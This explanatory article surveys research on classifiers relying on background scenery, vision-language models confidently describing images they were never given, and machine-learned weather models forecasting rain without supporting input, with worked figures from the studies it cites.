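A pneumonia classifier trained on data from both hospitals scored 93% on this measure when the test mixed their patients. Within each hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, it scored 81% at Mount Sinai and 73% at NIH. It scored 82% on the Indiana images.

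To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how they divided the cases between the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in training | Score on the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 74% | 73% |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 90% | 64% |

When the rates were unequal, the classifier scored much higher in the usual test but did worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the 26-point gap in the second row is too large to attribute to chance.

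### Larger models and more varied training data

More training data of the same kind does little to reduce a network's dependence on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on sets ranging from a quarter of their original dataset to four times its size. Accuracy improved with more data, but the drop in accuracy from a mismatched background stayed almost the same. Networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds, though the researchers could not fully explain why. More accurate networks in general also depended less on them.

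Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, repeated the background test with 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. The researchers pasted objects onto 1,137 scenes whose own objects they had erased, and ranked each pairing by how differently classifiers treat the new object and the old one. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant, and it fell for every model, including CLIP, despite its training on language.

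Bersch and colleagues used a generative model to fill the gaps left by erased objects. Six representative classifiers still predicted the erased object's label in 13.3% of the empty scenes, out of 1,000 possible labels. Xiao and colleagues had avoided this method because a generative model may add traces of what usually belongs in the gap, and such traces could account for part of the 13.3%.

Current vision-language models often misjudge whether an object is present when the scene suggests the wrong answer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked four of them, including GPT-5, whether particular objects were in a picture. On 50 ordinary questions, the models scored between 96 and 100 on a scale where guessing scores about 50. The researchers then used the same pictures but asked about objects that were unexpectedly present, or absent although the scene suggested them, and all four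 models' scores fell to about 60. GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. The new questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as the size of the objects.

On a larger set of 2,000 such questions, the best model scored 80 and GPT-5 scored 79. GPT-5's figures imply that it reported roughly one in seven absent objects as present and missed about three in ten of the objects that were there, so misses were the more common error.

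Some tests are built from known failures, and models score lower on them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 types of spurious correlation that led GPT-4o to make mistakes. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of its questions correctly, and training on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4%. Because the questions came from errors, the 37.1% does not indicate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) tested models on altered pictures and found that all the models were susceptible, to different degrees, to being misled by objects that usually occur together.

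A model's expectations can come from scenery, the wording of a question, or knowledge of the object. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed a typical object from each of 124 artificial scenes and asked models whether it was there, adding misleading statements of increasing certainty. They also asked about unusual objects that were present, with and without close-ups. Larger models made better use of the close-ups but were not consistently better at resisting the misleading statements. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), current models kept reporting that an essential part of an object was present after the part had been edited out, even when given a simulated perfect detector's result that it was absent.

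These results suggest that larger models and broader data have made the problem rarer on ordinary pictures but have not eliminated it. The improvement is hard to quantify because the newer tests use different questions from those of 2018 and 2020. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that most evaluations give one overall score that does not separate answers based on the object from answers based on its usual surroundings.

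### Why such pictures escape detection

A detector for unfamiliar inputs has little basis for flagging a photograph of an empty hillside, because the grass, light and slope match the training photographs and only the sheep is missing. Features that respond to grass take their usual values, so the picture resembles a familiar photograph of sheep. A detector that relies on the classifier's confidence does no better, because that confidence is 95%.

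A calibration test on held-out photographs from the same collection would not reveal the problem either. In the invented counts, 95 of every 100 hillside pictures contain sheep, so a stated 95% is perfectly calibrated for that collection, but not for the hikers' photographs.

Comparing the picture with the label can fail too. Li, Ling and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each picture matched the name of an object. The names of absent objects that suited the scene scored 22.9 on average, while the names of objects that were present but out of place scored 20.8. A check that accepted the better matches would tend to keep the false labels and reject the true ones. Finding these errors requires pictures that break the usual pairing of object and scenery, such as those with swapped backgrounds, or a separate search for the object itself.

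### When scenery is good evidence

Background scenery can help a classifier label objects correctly, so preventing it from using scenery would remove correct answers as well as false ones. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) notes that people, too, recognise objects better in coherent scenes than in scrambled ones. Xiao and colleagues point out that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. Bersch and colleagues found that placing objects on plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points.

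Bayes' rule supports using the scene to predict the object as long as the link between them is as strong in use as it was in training. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is five times as common with pneumonia as without it. At the pneumonia rates Zech and colleagues recorded, the same shadow means a 72% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 6% chance at NIH. A doctor who knew those rates would be right to take the hospital into account, but would have no basis for the same adjustment at a hospital whose rates were unknown.

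Context also shouldn't override what the picture shows. A white speck on a distant hill is more likely to be a sheep than a white speck in a kitchen, so the hill is a good reason to prefer that label. But when the whole field is clearly visible and empty, the scenery can't justify the label, because the label means that a sheep is in the picture.

Even a correlation that holds everywhere can be useless for a model's intended task. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse, and score well at many hospitals. But in an emergency department, it might miss patients who have not yet had a tube fitted.

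## How vision-language models describe images they were never given

A vision-language model can describe an image in detail even when it was given none. Asadi and colleagues at Stanford call such a reply a mirage. They distinguish it from a hallucination, in which a model invents details about an input it did receive. Their study, *Mirage*, appeared in March 2026 and tested models of the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 generation.

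### Why a question is enough to produce a description

In the usual design, an encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and a trained projection converts these into image tokens, which take the form that the language model uses for words. In the models that Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mirage Probes*, the image tokens come before the user's question. The language model processes the whole sequence, with each token drawing on those before it, and then produces its reply by continuing the sequence one token at a time.

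If the picture is missing, the model's input sequence is shorter but still valid. The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that an X-ray is present and shows a fracture. In training, descriptions of fractures followed questions like this one, so a description is a likely continuation.

Ahmed and colleagues express this as an average over the pictures that might have come with the question:

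p(a | q, no image) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) · p̂(v | q)

Here a is the answer, q is the question, v is a possible picture, and p̂(v | q) is the probability of that picture given the question in the training data. Suppose 70% of the pictures that accompany questions about moles show melanoma. If the model answers "melanoma" with 95% probability for those pictures and 5% for the others, its probability of answering "melanoma" without a picture is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. The formula assumes that a model without a picture averages its answers over the pictures it might have been given, and nobody has observed a model doing this calculation.

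Mirages do not depend on putting pictures and words in one sequence. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps image data out of the token sequence and receives it through separate connections. When Ahmed and colleagues gave it black or unrelated images, it still answered 71% of the time as if the images showed what the question asked about.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms an internal representation of a picture and describes it. In the other, it answers from the text without representing a picture. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two models to identify replies that hardly changed when the image was removed. On radiology questions, whose wording reveals little about the answer, the classifiers were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers mostly did worse on exam-style questions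 with more text. These results fit the idea of two kinds but support it only weakly, because a model that reads a scan correctly may give the same answer it would have given without the image.

### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

To measure how often models do this, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures that do not exist, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent each question as plain text, with no instructions and no hint that anything was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

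The models averaged over 60%. *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, The Decoder's news report on the study, gives a range of 90% to 100% once the researchers added instructions common in evaluations. One of these instructions, to base statements on the visual evidence, made mirages more frequent, although the model could only follow it correctly by pointing out that there was no visual evidence.

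The invented details were specific. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each citing structures that a pathologist would look for. Gemini-3-Pro gave a count of 98 people in a crowd.

Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed the missing picture more often in consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. Most of this difference disappeared when a line of text stated that the message had one attachment. Software often adds such a line automatically, so a failed upload could leave a model with the line but no picture.

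The measured rate also depends on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports results from removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. GPT-5's rate is far below the Phantom-0 average, though GPT-5 was among the models tested there. The two tests used different questions and prompts, and OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched on.

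The automatic judge probably doesn't explain the high rates on Phantom-0. Ahmed and colleagues compared a judge of the same type with human labels for 420 replies. Its labels closely matched the human ones when the image was blank, but it overcounted mirages when the image was real and unrelated. Phantom-0 has no images, so it resembles the blank case.

### Diagnoses of missing scans

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for 200 diagnoses of each of five missing images: a mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. Most answers named a disease, although "normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes. Melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack came up often.

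Each request began by stating that one image was attached, then directly asked for a diagnosis. The results therefore apply when software wrongly reports an attachment, which is the dangerous case in a hospital, but they don't show how often the model would invent a disease for someone who forgot to attach a scan.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Vision-language models can keep much of their accuracy on image benchmarks when the images are removed. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Three benchmarks covered general knowledge and video, and three covered medicine. The mirage score is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. It averaged 70% to 80% and reached 99% on medical benchmarks.

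The mirage score makes models look less dependent on images than they are, because it counts lucky guesses. A model that answers 60% of four-option questions correctly with images would get 25% right by guessing without them, for a mirage score of 42% (25/60). On yes/no questions, which make up the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, a model with 70% accuracy with images would get a mirage score of 71% (50/70) by guessing without them.

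For three of the benchmarks, the study gives the number of questions that each of three models answered correctly without images. The table shows these counts as percentages. The last column gives accuracy with images on the questions that remained after the researchers applied a filtering procedure called B-Clean.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
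|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
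| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

Guessing would give 25% on MMMU-Pro and about 20% on the other two benchmarks, so every model scored well above chance without the images. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept 63% to 75% of the accuracy they had with images on these benchmarks. Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate of the three with images, kept only 47% to 55%.

Images matter more for some types of question than others. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without the images. On microscopy questions, accuracy averaged 57% without the image and 60% with it. On questions about scanned documents, it rose from 12% to 89%, because the answer is usually printed on the page. Responses stating that the image was needed were also more common for the document questions. GPT-5.5 contributed little to these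 averages because it returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images.

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus took the Stanford results as a sign that jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. The document scores count against such a broad conclusion. Asadi and colleagues claim only that the usual benchmarks often don't show whether models used the images, not that models never use them.

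### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions from the text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They removed all the X-rays. On a private test set, the model outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the genuine ones.

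The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions beforehand. It must have learned patterns in them, such as which findings are common and how question writers phrase a correct option. The radiologists, unlike the model, had not studied 100,000 answered questions from the same source. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about skill at reading X-rays, but it shows that a model can score highly on this benchmark without that skill.

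Models without this special training also do well on ReXVQA without seeing the X-ray. The five models Ahmed and colleagues tested averaged 61% without the X-ray and 74% with it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### What happens when a model is told to guess

Earlier checks for questions that can be answered without their image usually told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions from the three benchmarks in the table under two conditions, both without images. In one condition they gave no warning, and in the other they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the warning on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

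The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when it treats the image as missing, but that when it behaves as if the image were there, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't otherwise use. If so, the earlier checks missed many questions that a model can answer without the image.

There are simpler explanations. Besides changing what the model was told about the image, the extra sentences asked for a guess and a written reason. The word "guess" might lead a model to do less work on the answer. Small changes in wording can also affect scores. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it. If GPT-5.1's training data included some of the published questions, a prompt closer to the familiar format might help it recall them.

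A third condition, in which the model is prompted for a best guess and a reason without being told that the image is missing, would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy fell just as far, the wording of the request would be responsible. Asadi and colleagues say their account of the mechanism is an inference, and the comparison covers only one model.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

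B-Clean is a proposed method for making existing benchmarks fairer. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images and without being told that they are missing. Researchers then delete each question that at least one model got right, and compare the models, now with images, on the remaining questions. They can also delete questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.

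With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each benchmark. Many of those questions could have been removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. With five options it is 49%. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, whereas pure guessing would have flagged 70%. It flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare. The share of removed questions is therefore a poor measure of how many give away their answers.

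The falls in accuracy after cleaning are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA is below what random guessing would give, which can happen because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. Whenever the model gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. A model that ignored images completely would therefore score zero, although it would do far better on the full benchmark.

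The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as evidence that blind answers had inflated the original rankings. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places, and after cleaning they were one or two points apart. With about 500 questions left, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the swaps could be due to chance. The large drops on the medical benchmarks are better evidence that blind answers mattered.

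### Tests of newer models

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour in models released after those in the Stanford study. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. Each question came with the correct image, an unrelated image from the same field, one from another field, or a black image. The researchers report mirages as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which had the correct image, so the highest possible rate was 75%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 57.3%, Kimi K3 68.9% and GPT-5.4 72.6%. Counting only the inputs without the correct image, the rates were 76%, 92% and 97%.

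Those figures are probably too high. The judge was given only the text of each reply, and such judges often count a reply as a mirage when the model has correctly described an unrelated picture it was given. For one small open model, Ahmed and colleagues got a mirage rate of 74% from such a judge and 39% from people.

Miah and colleagues also prompted the models to state, before answering, whether the image was related to the question. Claude Opus 4.8 then labelled only 15% of the black and unrelated images as related, Kimi K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. These models can usually detect that the evidence is missing, but with a basic prompt they answer anyway. Weaker models improved much less, and two small ones still labelled about 80% or more of the images as related.

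It is unclear whether mirages become rarer as models improve. According to The Decoder, newer versions of a model tended to have higher mirage rates than older ones in the Stanford study. But when Ahmed and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the rate fell from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion.

### Does training reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models guess because the usual grading gives no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer also costs c points, guessing pays only when

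p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for its results on missing images, saying that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident because training rewards it.

The argument works well for multiple-choice questions asked without their images, because a model that gets 45% of them right from the text would lose all those points by declining to answer. It works less well for Phantom-0, because the chance of guessing an unseen licence plate is practically zero, so a guess would lose no points but would hardly ever gain any. The argument also doesn't explain why a model claims to have seen something, since "There is no image, but B is the most likely option" would earn the same point as a false description.

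The account also assumes that training includes questions the model can't answer, whereas Ahmed and colleagues blame the lack of missing and mismatched images in the training data. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different sets of examples and measuring how often it then gave a mirage:

| Additional training examples | Black image | Unrelated image, same field | Unrelated image, other field |
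|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Correct images, plus declining unanswerable questions about them | 91% | 72% | 69% |
| Correct images, plus declining black images | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| Correct images, plus declining black and unrelated images | 0% | 17% | 1% |

Training on ordinary examples alone made mirages nearly universal, although no example rewarded a guess about a missing picture. When the model was also taught to decline unanswerable questions about real pictures, the rate was still well above its level before training. Teaching it to decline black images had no useful effect on unrelated images. Training on unrelated images generalized better. In other runs, teaching the model to decline unrelated images from the same field cut the rate for images from other fields to 5%, and teaching it to decline both kinds of unrelated image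 cut the rate for black images to 22%. Mirages were rarer still when the training examples covered all three kinds of input, but the model then also declined 22% of questions that had the correct image.

These results favour the missing-examples explanation, at least for this model. They are only a limited test of the grading explanation, because the researchers trained the model to imitate given answers and did not score its own. Both causes can also act together. A model trained without examples of missing images is not taught to mention when an image is missing, and developers have less reason to add such examples if the tests used to compare models give points for lucky guesses.

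## What weather models forecast when the input carries no information

Suppose it rains 6 mm on three days in ten and stays dry on the other seven, and a model's input contains no information about which days will be wet. If the model must forecast a single amount for each day, it can do no better than forecast the same amount every day. The best amount depends on the loss function, the penalty that training minimises.

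With squared error, a constant forecast of f mm has an average penalty of

0.3 × (6 − f)² + 0.7 × f²

which is lowest at the average rainfall, f = 1.8, so the model forecasts 1.8 mm every day. With absolute error, the average penalty is 0.3 × (6 − f) + 0.7 × f, which simplifies to 1.8 + 0.4f and is lowest at f = 0. A model trained this way never forecasts rain. For a model that gives probabilities, the best forecast is still the base rate, 30%.

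Users often need a yes-or-no forecast, so they may count any prediction above 0.1 mm as rain. Under that rule, the squared-error model predicts rain every day, which is a false alarm on the 70% of days that stay dry. If users care only about rainfall above 5 mm, the same model never predicts it and misses every wet day.

A generative model draws a plausible outcome at random, so it would forecast 6 mm on 30% of days, but those days would match the actual wet days only by chance. The table compares the forecasts under the 0.1 mm rule.

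| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error | False alarms, share of all days | Missed rain, share of all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 mm every day | 7.56 | 2.52 | 70% | 0% |
| 0 mm every day | 10.80 | 1.80 | 0% | 30% |
| 6 mm on a random 30% of days | 15.12 | 2.52 | 21% | 21% |

Real inputs usually contain some information, but the false alarms continue until a dry day is almost certain. If a day has probability p of 6 mm of rain and is otherwise dry, the best forecast under squared error is 6p, which exceeds 0.1 mm whenever p is above 1.7%. The model can therefore predict "rain" for a day that has a 98% chance of staying dry.

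### From one step to the next

A weather model also has to make forecasts from its own earlier forecasts. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in AIFS Single, the version that gives one forecast and is trained on squared error. Each six-hour step uses the two most recent states as input, so from the third step on, both inputs are the model's own forecasts.

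A weather model trained to minimize squared error predicts, at each step, roughly the average of what followed similar states in its training data. Real air pressure varies smoothly from place to place, so no state in that data led to a map of random specks. If the input contains such specks, the output tends to contain fewer of them, and the next step starts from something closer to ordinary weather. If each six-hour step kept 80% of whatever has no counterpart in the training data, about 4% of it would remain after 14 steps, or 84 hours.

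The specks may not shrink, because the model was trained only on real states and its own forecasts from them. If the unfamiliar part grew by 20% at each step, it would be about 13 times its original size after 84 hours.

Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS's forecast fields were already smooth after the first phase of training and became more blurred in the second. There, the model forecasts up to 72 hours ahead, using its own outputs as inputs, and the training penalises its errors. Weather is harder to predict at 72 hours than at six, so the forecast with the lowest squared error is closer to an average of many possibilities.

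### Starting a forecast from random numbers

Lizerbram and colleagues tested FourCastNetv2 by replacing all 73 variables at every grid point with random numbers. They drew the numbers from four distributions (normal, lognormal, uniform and chi-squared) and scaled them to match the statistics of the ERA5 data. Most values were therefore of ordinary size for their variable but unrelated to the values at neighbouring points.

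Sea-level pressure became a smooth, coherent map within 84 hours from all four starts, as did most of the other variables the researchers examined. Surface pressure, which is the pressure at the height of the ground, kept most of its randomness and developed only faint patterns. The two pressures should be almost identical over the sea, so the output was physically inconsistent. Relative humidity high in the atmosphere formed coherent patterns but kept some of the impossible negative values from the random start.

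The researchers also compared the sea-level pressure forecasts with the real weather of September 2018. The errors were large and skewed at first, then narrowed and centred near zero. This is weak evidence of skill, because any smooth map with typical pressures is closer to a real day than noise is. The forecast would have to match the real date better than a map of average September pressure does to show that it contained information about that date.

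In the experiment, FourCastNetv2 generated pressure patterns and winds that had no basis in its input. A forecaster or another program might infer rain from them, but the model did not predict rain itself, because rain is not among its variables.

In a separate experiment, Lizerbram and colleagues added noise to real atmospheric data for 13 September 2018, when Hurricane Florence was approaching the United States. They repeated each noise level 30 times. Noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation hardly affected the forecast track. Track errors grew once the noise reached 20%, but even at 50% the forecast storm still moved in roughly the right direction.

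The noise in those runs averaged zero. When the researchers added noise with a non-zero average, the forecasts turned into nonsense within a few steps. They suggest this happens because the model standardises each variable by subtracting its usual mean and dividing by its usual standard deviation. Noise that averages zero largely cancels out across neighbouring points, but a bias shifts every point in the same direction, and the offset can grow as it passes through the network. The smallest bias they tested was 2% of a variable's mean. For sea-level pressure, this is about 20 hPa at every point on Earth, similar to the difference between fair weather and a storm.

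### Whether a smooth forecast is a robust one

Lizerbram and colleagues conclude that FourCastNetv2 is robust in several respects, one of which is that it produces coherent forecasts from random starts. They call a model robust if it handles imperfect inputs gracefully and gives a stable prediction.

This fits the hurricane runs, because a noisy map of Florence still contains the hurricane, and ignoring the noise improves the forecast. A random start contains no weather to recover, so the best response would be an error message or the usual frequencies for the season. FourCastNetv2 instead gives a single definite map, and someone seeing only the sea-level pressure would have little reason to suspect that the input was meaningless. The runs that diverged were less stable but arguably safer, since no forecaster would use them.

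As a safeguard, the researchers propose keeping each variable within its physical limits, such as 0% to 100% for relative humidity. This would make the output more realistic, but silently replacing a negative humidity with zero would also remove one of the few visible signs that the input was wrong. The range check should therefore also raise a warning.

### Blurred rain and generated rain

Squared error blurs rain across space for the same reason that it leads to a forecast of 1.8 mm every day. Suppose a shower will bring 6 mm to one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances. A model that forecasts 6 mm for one town and none for the other has a total squared error of zero if it is right and 72 if it is wrong, an average of 36. The wrong forecast is penalised both where rain fell and where it didn't, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Forecasting 3 mm for both towns gives 18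 every time, so training favours light rain everywhere over a sharp shower in one place.

Cloud cover shows the effect clearly because skies are most often either clear or fully overcast. AIFS Single forecasts these extremes too rarely and values in between too often. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* reports that this happens even for low, flat cloud, which usually covers all of the sky or none of it, and that ECMWF's physics-based model usually forecasts one extreme or the other. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) attributes the rainfall errors of GraphCast, a Google model also trained on squared error, to smoothing. The evaluation found the model's winds far more realistic than its rain.

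Generative models produce sharp rain forecasts by drawing one possible outcome at a time. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs. GenCast starts each draw from random noise and repeatedly refines it into a plausible next state. The Functional Generative Network (FGN) feeds the same 32 random numbers into its layers for the whole globe, which helps keep the weather in each run consistent from place to place. When the input makes showers likely but does not determine where they will fall, each run of either model still places them in specific locations.

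Assouline, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *SwAIther-Precip*, built a system that generates most of the fine detail in its rainfall maps. One network corrects AIFS's rainfall over Switzerland on a grid of about 31 km. A second then draws rain on a 1 km grid using only the corrected rainfall and the terrain, so it fills in roughly 900 small squares for each large one. Its 12 versions share a broad pattern but differ in the details. The generated rain varies as Swiss rain typically does, down to a scale of about 4 km, but the exact position of a shower in any one version is partly chance.

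The researchers correct the coarse forecast first because generating detail from a flawed one could amplify its errors. For example, a broad area of false drizzle might turn into convincing local showers.

Averaging many generated forecasts brings back the blur. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) reports that averaging its generative system's runs removed some of the finest detail. The runs did well as probability forecasts. In 96 test cases from 2025, the average forecast chance of more than 0.1 mm of rain was only slightly below the observed frequency.

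The same study reports that the set of runs had a 54% lower error than a single forecast, measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to forecasts that give a whole distribution. Part of such a gain comes from stating the uncertainty. In the rain example, a forecast of a 30% chance of 6 mm has a CRPS of 1.26, half the 2.52 for a constant forecast of 1.8 mm, although neither forecast contains any information about the day.

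A blurred amount can still contain much of the information that a generative model gives directly. Nath and colleagues compared rainfall forecasts over Africa after converting each model's output into probabilities. They based the conversion on how much rain had followed each forecast amount in past cases, assuming that a higher forecast never means that less rain is likely. In the rain example, this method would turn 1.8 mm into a 30% chance of 6 mm. After this correction, GraphCast was about as skilful as FGN over the years covered by both, though FGN was significantly better at longer range. Many of the false alarms in the rain example therefore come from reading an average as a prediction that rain will fall.

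### Rain under dry skies

Real models do predict rain over dry ground, and Assouline and colleagues measured how often. They compared forecasts made six hours to six days ahead by AIFS Single 1.0, the first version ECMWF put into regular service, with Swiss radar and rain-gauge measurements from 2019 to 2023. They counted a grid cell as wet if it had more than 0.1 mm in six hours. The model had about 1.84 million false alarms and 100,000 misses. When at most 5% of the area was wet, rain covered an average of 1.1% of it, but AIFS forecast rain over 19%.

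Some of these false alarms were slightly misplaced edges of real rain. But about three in five were more than two grid cells from any observed rain, an estimate inferred from the rates at which the correction network removed different kinds of false alarm. The network removed 65% of all false alarms while keeping about 90% of the correctly forecast rain, so AIFS's output often contained enough information to identify the false rain.

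An earlier version of AIFS also forecast light rain too often and produced negative rainfall amounts. Moldovan and colleagues reduced both problems by adding a final ReLU and keeping it in place during training. Without the ReLU, the network is penalised on a dry day for any output other than exactly zero. The ReLU turns every negative output into zero, so any negative value counts as dry. The raw outputs before the ReLU were strongly negative over the Sahara and rose towards zero near rain. Retraining the new model without the ReLU returned its rainfall skill to about the old level, which is good evidence that the ReLU caused the improvement.

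The ReLU doesn't change the best forecast when the outcome is uncertain. In the rain example, that forecast is still 1.8 mm. AIFS Single 1.0 already had the ReLU when it produced the Swiss false alarms. Moldovan and colleagues found that the revised model still forecast light rain slightly too often compared with ECMWF's physics-based model, and heavy rain too rarely.

Version 1.0 could also forecast rain day after day under high pressure and cloudless skies at certain fixed points, including one in the Fens of eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. The amount was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF traced the fault to an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain, which arose because training gave soil moisture too much weight. The fault resembles an image classifier treating grass as evidence of sheep, since wet soil and rain usually occur together. ECMWF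 cut the weight of soil moisture by a factor of 100, and the false rain disappeared from the version it released in summer 2025.

ECMWF also reports that AIFS Single repeatedly forecasts tiny amounts of rain, below about 0.1 mm in six hours, over places like the Sahara when rain looks impossible. Squared error cannot be the only cause, because ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes the same fault in the probabilistic version, which is trained on CRPS. The fault may occur because such small errors add almost nothing to either loss. A forecast of 0.05 mm on a dry day has an absolute error of 0.05 mm and a squared error of 0.0025 mm². Over ten days, however, these amounts can add up to a visible total.

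Evaluations elsewhere show that the bias depends on the setting. *MAUSAM* (2025) tested AI models on India's 2022 monsoon and found that all forecast light to moderate rain too often and days above 50 mm too rarely, as expected from blurring. But *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and AIFS were too wet overall during these events, in which long bands of moist air bring heavy rain to many coasts. In one-day-ahead forecasts, both models produced moderate to heavy rain more often than satellites observed.

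Squared error alone doesn't explain why a model forecasts too much rain in total. In the rain example, ten days at 1.8 mm add up to 18 mm, the same amount that falls on the three wet days. The extra rain must come from something else, such as biases in the training data or differences between those data and the satellite measurements. The starting state also matters. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) cites a finding that GraphCast forecasts more light rain when it starts from the American weather agency's estimate of the atmosphere than when it starts from ECMWF's.

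### When an invented detail does harm

An invented shower isn't always a problem for the person using the forecast. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, uses the term "corrosive hallucination" to separate harmful inventions from harmless ones. An error is corrosive if it changes what people conclude or decide from the output, isn't a deliberate simplification, and nobody has a method for identifying when it is more likely to happen.

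Whether an output misleads depends on how people interpret it. Rathkopf gives the example of a website of computer-generated cats, whose pictures are false as portraits of particular cats but accurate as examples of what cats look like. Similarly, a shower that a model generates over a town can mislead a farmer who treats it as a prediction for their field, but it is harmless to a forecaster who treats it as one possibility among many.

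The false rain in the Fens shows how the second condition can change over time even when the model's output stays the same. Before anyone noticed the pattern, 25 mm of rain under a clear sky could mislead users, who had no way to expect it. After ECMWF published the fault, users could allow for it at the affected points, although it did not appear in every run.

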